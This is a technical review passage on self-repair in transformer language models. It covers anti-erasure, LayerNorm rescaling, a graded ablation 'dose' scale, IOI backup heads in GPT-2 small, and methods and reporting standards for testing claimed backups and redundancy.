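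One mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the right answer, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The network seems to have repaired the other 0.7, although no component has switched on to help. In Llama-7B, whose MLP sublayers have 11,008 neurons each, the most compensating neuron in the last sublayer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of tokens. Picking out the largest changes makes the compensation look concentrated in fewer neurons than it is, because many others shift slightly in both directions and cancel out.

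The other mechanism is LayerNorm, the step that rescales the running sum before the model converts it into logits. It divides by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with nothing but this step after it, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

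For example, if the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the factor falls so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one last-layer head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, 99% when they used averages and 100% when they used zeros.

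### A dose scale for the removed signal

Ahmad and colleagues replaced the single ablation with a graded series. Their models read a statement and answer "True" or "False". Each statement is paired with another that differs only in the fact it asserts and has the opposite answer. For example, a sentence about the Colosseum might name Rome in one version and Paris in the other.

They first identified a "core" of one or two neurons per model. Giving the core the values it has on the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the model's total effect on the answer. They then set the core to values between and beyond those two. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$, then dose $\lambda$ sets it to

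$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a').$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its clean value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, so it no longer indicates which of the two statements the model was given. A dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value, which signals the opposite answer. For example, if the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, doses of +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1 on the true statement set it to 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2.

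Every ordinary ablation also has a place on this scale. Solving the formula for a replacement value $v$ gives

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

In the example, zeroing the neuron is meant to delete the signal but does not do so for either statement. On the true statement, it gives a dose of 2(0 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal.

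**Averages.** With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average activation is close to the typical midpoint, so the average dose is close to 0. But the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. If the average is 4 and a pair has activations of 5.2 and 4.8, the dose on the first statement is 2(4 − 5)/0.4 = −5. Ahmad and colleagues observed doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1.

When the values come from another statement chosen at random, the dose is near −1 if that statement has the opposite answer. If it has the same answer, the dose is near +1 and almost nothing changes. The average dose may therefore be 0 even though few individual runs receive a dose near 0.

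The experimenter therefore doesn't control how much of the signal a standard ablation removes, and studies that use different replacement values may report different amounts of compensation from the same component. On IOI, replacing the name movers with their averages gives a median dose of about 0. But for name mover 9.6, 40% of sentence pairs receive a dose outside the range −1 to +1, compared with 8% for 9.9.

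### A second intervention inside the dosed model

The next step is to measure how later parts of the network respond. Ahmad and colleagues work with "directions", which are single neurons or parts of a sublayer's output that always add the same vector to the running sum, multiplied by an activation. For a direction $r$ and a dose $\lambda$, the procedure is:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose $\lambda$, and record the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.
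2. Run the partner statement with the core at dose $\lambda$ on the partner's own scale, and record the activation of $r$.
3. Run the first statement at dose $\lambda$ again, this time giving $r$ the activation from step 2.
4. Subtract the score in step 3 from the score in step 1. The difference, $E_r(\lambda)$, is the contribution of $r$.

A positive contribution means that $r$ supports the right answer, and a negative one means that $r$ opposes it. Both scores come from the dosed model, so the harm done by the dose cancels out.

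The activation of $r$ can differ between the two dosed runs because the core differs or because other parts of the network do. The core's value differs by $\lambda(a - a')$, which is proportional to the dose. If the dose doesn't affect the other inputs to $r$, and $r$ and the later layers respond linearly, the contribution is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution of direction $r$ when the core carries no signal. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much the core's signal adds to or subtracts from the answer through $r$. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a "counterweight" if its slope is negative and a "relay" if its slope is positive.

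In the first table, the opponent has an own term of 0 and a slope of −0.4, so it contributes −0.4 at dose +1, 0 at dose 0 and +0.4 at dose −1. It opposes the core throughout. At dose −1 the core favours the wrong answer, so opposing it helps the right one. An analyst who measured only the two ends would think the component had changed its behaviour to compensate. The restrained supporter has the same slope but an own term of +0.4, so it looks dormant in the intact model.

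A neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follows the opponent's pattern. Its own term is −1.79 and its slope is −1.16, so the line gives −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 at dose −1. Neutralising the core raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16 logits, which looks like compensation, but the neuron lowers the right answer's score throughout this range.

### Results on true and false statements

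Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions before running any dose. They identified the tokens that each direction raises or lowers most, and kept the direction if either group included words about truth or falsity. This avoids the circularity of choosing components because they moved after an ablation. They fitted the lines at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The last column gives the share of the variation at these held-out doses that the lines predict.

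| Model | Directions after the core | Reliable slope | Opposing | Reinforcing | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

The held-out doses make this test more informative than a full ablation. A direction that stayed at its resting value until the core had lost most of its signal would fall well off the line at +½, but the typical error was only 9% of the direction's range. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out doses better than the fitted line did, so the response curves slightly. The test shows a smooth, nearly linear response, and it applies only between +1 and −1. Beyond −1, most responses level off.

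The averages could still hide switches, because each one covers 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If a direction switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, with the thresholds spread evenly, the average would also be a straight line. Plotting the response for individual statements would show whether this happens.

The trained weights are separate evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. In each model, the slope tended to be steeper where the vector the core writes aligned better with the weights through which the later direction reads the running sum (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The alignment does not predict the slope's sign, and it tracks the direction's effect in the intact model about equally well. The same main directions also responded in the versions of the four models from before instruction training.

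A slope can be reliable but very small. The steepest in Llama is −0.032 logits, and cancelling that neuron's contribution at dose −1 lowers the remaining score on true statements by only 1.7%. In Gemma, by contrast, one neuron restores 17% of what the swapped core removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. Opposition of this kind could therefore explain much of the self-repair in some models and very little in others.

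### Seven of ten heads in the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues applied the law to GPT-2 small to test it on components that other researchers had chosen. They paired each IOI sentence with a copy in which the two names are swapped, and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of interest lie in later layers, where the dose can reach them.

| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
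| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, flat |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, flat |

All seven heads that follow the law have negative slopes. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, accounts for about 71% of their combined slope. The two backups with the steepest slopes, 11.2 and 10.2, are also the two whose effects changed most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers. Head 11.6 is one of the two extra heads that Gong and colleagues identified without removing anything, and is not among Wang and colleagues' eight backups.

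The response of 11.10 falls and then rises because it reads the core largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues added 10.7 to the core, which stopped 10.7 from responding freely, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight (R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97) and its slope nearly quadrupled. Two opposing heads can therefore mask each other, just as two backups can.

The coupling's strength correlated at 0.82 with the alignment between the name movers' output and the weights that determine where a later head attends. There was no such correlation for the weights that determine what a head matches or copies. With only ten heads, this evidence is suggestive, but it is consistent with the name movers' output steering later heads away from the name.

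The slopes of the weaker heads are less certain. More than a third of the weight in each fit comes from the clean run. When Ahmad and colleagues left that run out, two of the ten heads no longer passed the test, and one earlier head, which the dose cannot affect, began to pass.

### How much comes from rescaling

Rescaling offers a third explanation of growth, since it could enlarge every later component's effect without any component changing what it does. The three studies that measured this found different shares:

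- Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. They treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit extreme percentages to between 0 and 100%.
- Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalising factors frozen at their values from the intact run. The labelled backups kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling accounts for about a fifth of it.
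- Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest directions of three models, and at most 0.6% at dose −1.

These figures are compatible because both the interventions and the scores differ. Deleting an output usually shortens the running sum, but swapping a neuron's activation for the opposite one does not necessarily do so, and Ahmad and colleagues say their bound does not apply to deletion. As for the scores, rescaling by 2% in the earlier example adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but would add only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3.

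Rescaling also cannot explain a change of sign, because multiplying a negative contribution by a positive factor leaves it negative. But it does make backups harder to identify. When Gong and colleagues froze the rescaling, the AUC for recovering the labelled backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, so rescaling had been inflating the effects of heads that were not backups. Freezing it is therefore a useful control whichever account of the backups is right.

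### Recruitment can be gradual too

As Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one by one, the average effect of ablating a labelled backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 logits. The effect for randomly chosen heads stayed between 0.009 and 0.017. They interpret this as the backups taking over gradually as damage to the primary circuit increases.

They also turned all three name movers down together in steps of a quarter. The backups' average effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, an increase of 0.014 or 0.015 at each step. This is almost exactly the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues' law predicts, with no sign of a shared threshold at which the backups switch on. Each figure is again an average over eight heads and many prompts.

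A straight line does not rule out a dormant backup, however. In the earlier formula for two copies, $4[q + (1-q)b]$, turning copy A down gradually lowers $q$ from 1 to 0, and the effect of ablating copy B is $4 - 4q$. With $q$ as the dose, this is a line with an own term of 4 and a slope of −4, even though B never lowers the right answer's score. A negative slope therefore fits both accounts. A negative contribution in the intact model is stronger evidence for opposition. Many of the true/false directions have one, and so does backup 11.2 in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' ablations. The IOI backups as a group do not. They already support the right name slightly before any removal, so "restrained supporter" describes them better than "dormant" or "opposing".

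Rushing and Nanda speculate that a network might contain such components because of iterative inference, in which many components can do the same job and the first to do it also signals that it is done. When they gave the IOI backups the running sum that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. The backups also sometimes copy names in ordinary text, so they don't act only when other heads fail. In GPT-2 medium, adding a head's own output to its input reduced its contribution in proportion to the amount added. A later head that does less because the work is already done would look like a counterweight on the dose scale and like a recruit after an ablation. They also note evidence against the idea, including that the network does not seem to make up for the loss of previous-token and induction heads.

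In an earlier result, ablating name mover 9.9 alone barely affected backup 11.2, although 11.2 responded more than any other backup to the loss of all three name movers. If 11.2 responded in proportion to their combined signal, losing 9.9, the strongest of the three, should have caused a substantial part of that change. Perhaps 11.2 responds mainly to the other two, or only when little of the signal remains, as a switch would. Separate dose series for each name mover and for all three together could distinguish these possibilities.

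Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not exclude genuine recruitment, in which a component has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Their main evidence comes from one task, one answer position, and statements that the models judged correctly in both versions. They also chose directions with legible vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 opposing to 16 reinforcing describes that selection and not the whole network. A backup that writes no recognisable words about truth would not be in the sample.

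## Checking that a reported backup is real

When removing one component increases another's effect, the second may be a backup, but this needs checking. The damaged network may be fragile in general, the second component may support almost everything the model does, or its larger effect may not help the behaviour survive. Gong and colleagues checked their ranking of IOI backups for these problems, and most of their tests would work for any list of candidates.

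### Removing a different set of heads

If growth only reflects general damage, the same candidates should rise no matter which heads the experimenter removes. Gong and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers with other primary sets and measuring how well the ranking still recovered the eight labelled backups.

| Heads removed | Drop in logit difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 0.941 |
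| Random heads with a similar drop | 0.30 | 0.426 |
| Random heads | −0.15 | 0.492 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.09 | 0.536 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1.31 | 0.688 |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 0.359 |

They then used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in average depth, damage to the logit difference, and the size of the change in all the logits. On two new samples of prompts, these sets recovered the backups with an average AUC of 0.40, while the name movers scored 0.94 and 0.93. General damage of this size therefore doesn't produce the ranking.

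However, the matching uses the damage that remains after the network has compensated. The name movers directly supply 2.52 logits, but removing them does only 0.28 logits of damage. A random set that does the same damage when removed probably supplied much less than 2.52. The same backups might therefore respond to the loss of another equally strong signal about the names. The result for S-inhibition heads also suggests this, since these heads steer the name movers and removing them recovers some of the backups.

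### Freezing the candidates

Growth shows that ablating a candidate now changes the output more. It doesn't show that the candidate's reaction to the removal keeps the behaviour going. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then froze eight candidates at the outputs they had in the intact model. A frozen head keeps doing what it did before, so the model loses only the head's reaction. For primary set $S$ and frozen heads $X$, the loss is

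$$L(X) = \Delta(S) - \Delta(S,\ X \text{ frozen}).$$

When the name movers are removed, the labelled backups directly contribute an extra 1.11 logits. Freezing the backups prevents this increase, but the logit difference falls by only 0.57, presumably because later components compensate for the rest.

Freezing the eight heads whose effects grew most after the removal lowered the logit difference by 0.90. Freezing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered it by only 0.03, so heads can have large effects in the damaged network and still change little when the name movers are removed. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by an average of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

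A large drop in the logit difference doesn't prove that the frozen heads are backups, because freezing heads that oppose the right answer can also cause one. A negative name mover frozen at full strength keeps suppressing the right name after the name movers are removed, which lowers the logit difference. When Gong and colleagues chose heads by the change in their direct contribution, they repeatedly selected negative name mover 10.7, and freezing it lowered the logit difference by 1.62.

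The eight heads with the most growth also had an effect while the name movers were present. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.112 with the name movers and 0.136 without them. For the labelled backups, the average more than doubled when the name movers were removed. The growth ranking therefore seems to include both recruited heads and heads that already mattered.

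### Comparing the circuit's response with the model's

Gong and colleagues also put a number on completeness, the requirement that a circuit and the full model respond alike to the same removal. Let $\Delta_C$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit $C$ remain active and all others output their averages. The circuit's response to losing $S$, and its gap from the full set of heads $\Omega$, are

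$$r(C) = \Delta_C - \Delta_{C \setminus S}, \qquad D(C) = |\,r(\Omega) - r(C)\,|.$$

Suppose that removing the name movers reduces performance by 0.28 logits in the full model but by 0.75 in a circuit without backups. The drop is 0.47 logits larger in the circuit because it has nothing to take over from the missing heads.

Gong and colleagues measured a gap of 0.474 for the primary circuit, which lacks the backups. Adding the eight heads with the most growth halved the gap to 0.236, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.499. The documented circuit, which includes the labelled backups, had a gap of 0.300. But the smallest gap, 0.181, came from adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal. Only about one of these eight is a labelled backup, and freezing all eight had almost no effect.

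The heads that give the smallest gap may not be the right ones, because the gap only compares two averages. In the example above, a circuit that loses 1 logit on half of the sentences and gains 0.44 on the other half loses 0.28 on average, so its gap is zero even if the full model loses 0.28 on every sentence. Adding heads with large effects may also preserve more of the model's general computation, which could bring the circuit's average response closer to the model's even if the missing backups are still left out.

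### Removing the candidates with the name movers

Gong and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a knockout test. They removed the name movers together with eight candidates, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one they got by removing the name movers and the labelled backups. The distance in the table is the average absolute difference between these two values. The last column shows how much the removal damaged predictions on unrelated text, measured as KL divergence from the intact model.

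| How the eight heads were chosen | Labelled backups among them | Loss when frozen | Gap | Distance | Unrelated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4 | 0.90 | 0.236 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Ratio of later to earlier size | 5.75 | 0.69 | 0.258 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Effect size after removal | 1 | 0.03 | 0.181 | 1.71 | 0.47 |
| Co-activation with name movers | 3 | 1.97 | 0.403 | 1.79 | 0.15 |
| Gradient, intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.309 | 2.70 | 0.47 |
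| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.499 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Labelled backups | 8 | 0.57 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.09 |

The heads chosen by effect size are important, but most of them are not the missing backups. Although they have the smallest gap, removing them hurts performance on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the heads chosen by growth. Their knockout is also further from the labelled knockout than a random knockout is.

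The drop in task accuracy would be an even worse guide to which heads are backups. Removing the labelled backups along with the name movers leaves IOI accuracy at 71%, and removing the growth heads instead of the labelled backups leaves it at 78%. Removing the heads selected by gradient instead lowers it to 18%, although none of them are labelled backups.

Gong and colleagues conclude that the growth heads closely match the labelled intervention, but this seems too strong for the logit difference. The growth heads' distance from that intervention is 0.99, which is large given that removing all eleven labelled heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30. Random heads have a distance of 1.24, which is 0.25 more (95% interval 0.16 to 0.34). The match is better for the full prediction at the answer position, where the KL divergence from the labelled knockout is 0.17 for growth heads and 0.47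 for random heads. The ratio does at least as well as growth in every column except the two that come from freezing and the gap, and its freezing loss is closer than growth's to that of the labelled backups.

The distance requires known backups, but an analyst can measure unrelated damage in any model. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues combine it with the damage to the target task in a score called net:

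$$\text{Net} = \min(1, \text{Kill}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \max(0, \text{Kill}_j).$$

Kill is the normalised damage defined earlier, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains the other tasks. If a set has a kill of 0.9 on IOI and 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 on four other tasks, its net score is 0.9 − 0.6/4 = 0.75. The formula counts the −0.2 as zero, so an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another.

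### Other mechanisms and other models

Other circuits had no labels, so Gong and colleagues used freezing as the standard. They removed one type of head at a time from GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads) and tested each removal on three kinds of prompt. For every remaining head, they measured repair, the loss from freezing that head alone after the removal. They calculated growth and repair from separate prompts.

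Heads with more growth tended to carry more repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the relationship is weak, so a head's growth is at best a reason to test it further. The mean rank correlation is 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). It is about 0.20 for name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, but only 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. A perfect match would be surprising, because growth ignores direction and covers all the logits, while repair counts only support for the behaviour. Many heads also probably do little of either, so noise determines much of their ranking.

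The second comparison used eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and chose ten more heads by growth. They removed all fourteen and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the second copy of a repeated random sequence. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they removed the four primary heads and ten random ones.

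Random heads are a weak baseline. Removing the growth heads did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in only five of the eight models, and it also did more damage than removing heads chosen by single ablation in only five of the eight. A gradient method that never removes the primary set did slightly better than growth on average (6.86 against 6.70 times the random damage, weighting each model family equally).

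The test also favors the heads that do the most damage when knocked out, and the IOI knockouts had already shown that this damage doesn't reliably identify backups. Without a check on unrelated text, the result shows that the chosen heads matter for copying, but not that they take over when the strongest induction heads are missing.

### Removing a community of induction heads

Other studies have tested groups of heads without using the growth score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) used only the weights of GPT-2 small to group its heads by how well the directions one head writes align with those a later head reads. One group of 30 heads contained the five strongest induction heads.

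Wang gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much lower its prediction loss was on the copy. The next table shows how much of this reduction disappeared when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages.

| Heads ablated | Number | Copying advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other members of the group | 24 | 13.5% |
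| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% |

Ablating random sets with as many heads in each layer as the whole group reduced copying by a median of only 1.9%. Ablating the whole group hardly changed the loss on the first copy, so the ablation specifically stopped the copying.

The clearest redundancy is between head 4.11 and the other 24 heads. Their interaction is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = +57.5 points, so each can largely make up for the loss of the other. The interaction between the induction heads and the remaining 25 heads is 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39.0 points. The negative sign is consistent with the two groups working in sequence, because previous-token heads feed induction heads. A ceiling effect could also explain much of it, since the total loss can't go much above about 100%.

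Wang writes that the whole group destroys far more than the sum of its parts and takes this as a sign of redundancy. The description fits if the group is divided into three parts, which sum to 76.2%, but not if it is divided into two, which sum to 133.7%. Anyone who claims that a group is redundant should therefore specify how they divided it.

In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five induction heads destroys 4.7% of the advantage, ablating the rest of their group destroys 75.4%, and ablating both destroys 93.4%. The interaction between the two parts is +13.3 points (93.4 − 4.7 − 75.4), which suggests that they overlap.

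The controls are less helpful in some other models. In GPT-Neo, random sets of heads matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of the advantage, so Wang does not count this model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, such sets destroyed 90.5%, but they shared 222 of their 443 heads with the group under test because several layers had too few other heads. Sets of the same size drawn entirely from outside the group destroyed 2.9%, but they were not matched by layer.

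### Components that every task needs

A group can pass a random control because it contains components that the model needs for almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, which estimate importance from gradients. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit on 200 new examples and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP sublayers.

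The circuits were consistent. The shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an individual example. For most tasks, removing it did more harm than removing the random set. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points.

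Circuits built from individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's, but the shared circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for an individual example. The size of the components therefore affects whether a circuit looks specific to its task.

The choice of attribution method also affects which components appear in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the share of components in either circuit that occur in both. Circuits found by the two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by the first method for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP sublayers, which make up 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B.

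Li and Subramani's comparison would expose a false backup, although they did not study backups themselves. If removing the supposed backup heads harms other tasks as much as the task being studied, the heads probably provide something more general. Comparing them with a random set of the same size may not reveal this, because random sets can be too easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of its own size, so the control could not separate better circuits from worse ones.

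### When heads act together but do not help

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped attention heads that tend to focus on the same examples. Xu then zeroed each group and compared the effects on prediction loss, accuracy and the correct token's logit with those of zeroing five random groups of the same size. Four groups passed this test in two models of about a billion parameters each, though one group passed only weakly.

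The fifth group came from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Xu had divided the examples by the route they took through the model. The heads' grouping on one route matched known head types better than groupings from random divisions of the examples, by 3.05 standard deviations. These heads do act together, but they don't support the model's predictions, which improved when the group was ablated. The loss fell by 0.65 on examples from that route, compared with 0.08 for random groups, and by 1.25 on the other examples, compared with 0.20.

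The IOI results show a milder version of this problem. Ranking heads by co-activation with the name movers recovers the labelled backups almost as well as ranking them by growth, but the top eight heads by co-activation do worse in the knockout comparison. Heads that are active together are worth testing as possible substitutes, but only an intervention can confirm that one substitutes for another.

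Xu's results also show why a report should give effects in their original units. On natural text, ablating a group in OLMo 1B raised the loss by 1.44, which is 36 standard deviations above the random controls. On synthetic text, ablating another group raised it by 1.85, which is only 1.8 standard deviations above the controls. The controls had a standard deviation of 0.04 on natural text and 0.69 on synthetic text. With only five controls, the estimate of the spread is also unreliable, and a group with a larger effect than all five has a p-value of 1/6 by rank alone.

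Xu recommends the right token's logit as the main measure. In Pythia 1B, ablating a group lowered this logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05, and Xu suggests that later pathways partly reconstructed the lost output. The definition of the loss allows a simpler explanation:

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_i e^{z_i} - z_{\text{right}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If $z_{\text{right}}$ falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must fall by 2.95. The ablation therefore lowered the logits that dominate the sum by nearly as much as it lowered $z_{\text{right}}$. A shift shared by all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it is not evidence of redundancy. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the group has some function, but the drop of 3 logits exaggerates it. The logit difference avoids this problem because a shared shift cancels out.

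### What a report should state

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studies how language models learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, is a useful model for reporting. Gao and Gao chose each set of heads on one sample of prompts and confirmed it on a fresh sample, with random heads from the same layers as a control. These checks showed where naming individual heads would mislead. About twenty heads write a sentence's class into its label, but ablating six named heads from this group had no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao therefore attribute that role to a population of heads.

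For a claim about backups or redundancy, readers need at least the following:

- The group's members, the rule and cut-off that selected them, and any division into parts. For a conditional effect, also the primary set and how the analyst found it.
- The direction of the intervention, ablation or restoration.
- The replacement value, including the corrupted prompts if it came from another run.
- The metric, with signed effects before and after the removal as well as the change.
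- The null hypothesis, including what additive components would produce on the same measure.
- The controls: how many random sets there were, what they matched, whether they overlapped with the group, and how much their results varied. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, also compares each circuit with an equally large selection based on the size of the weights.
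- The examples used for selection and those used for testing, with the number in each and any overlap.
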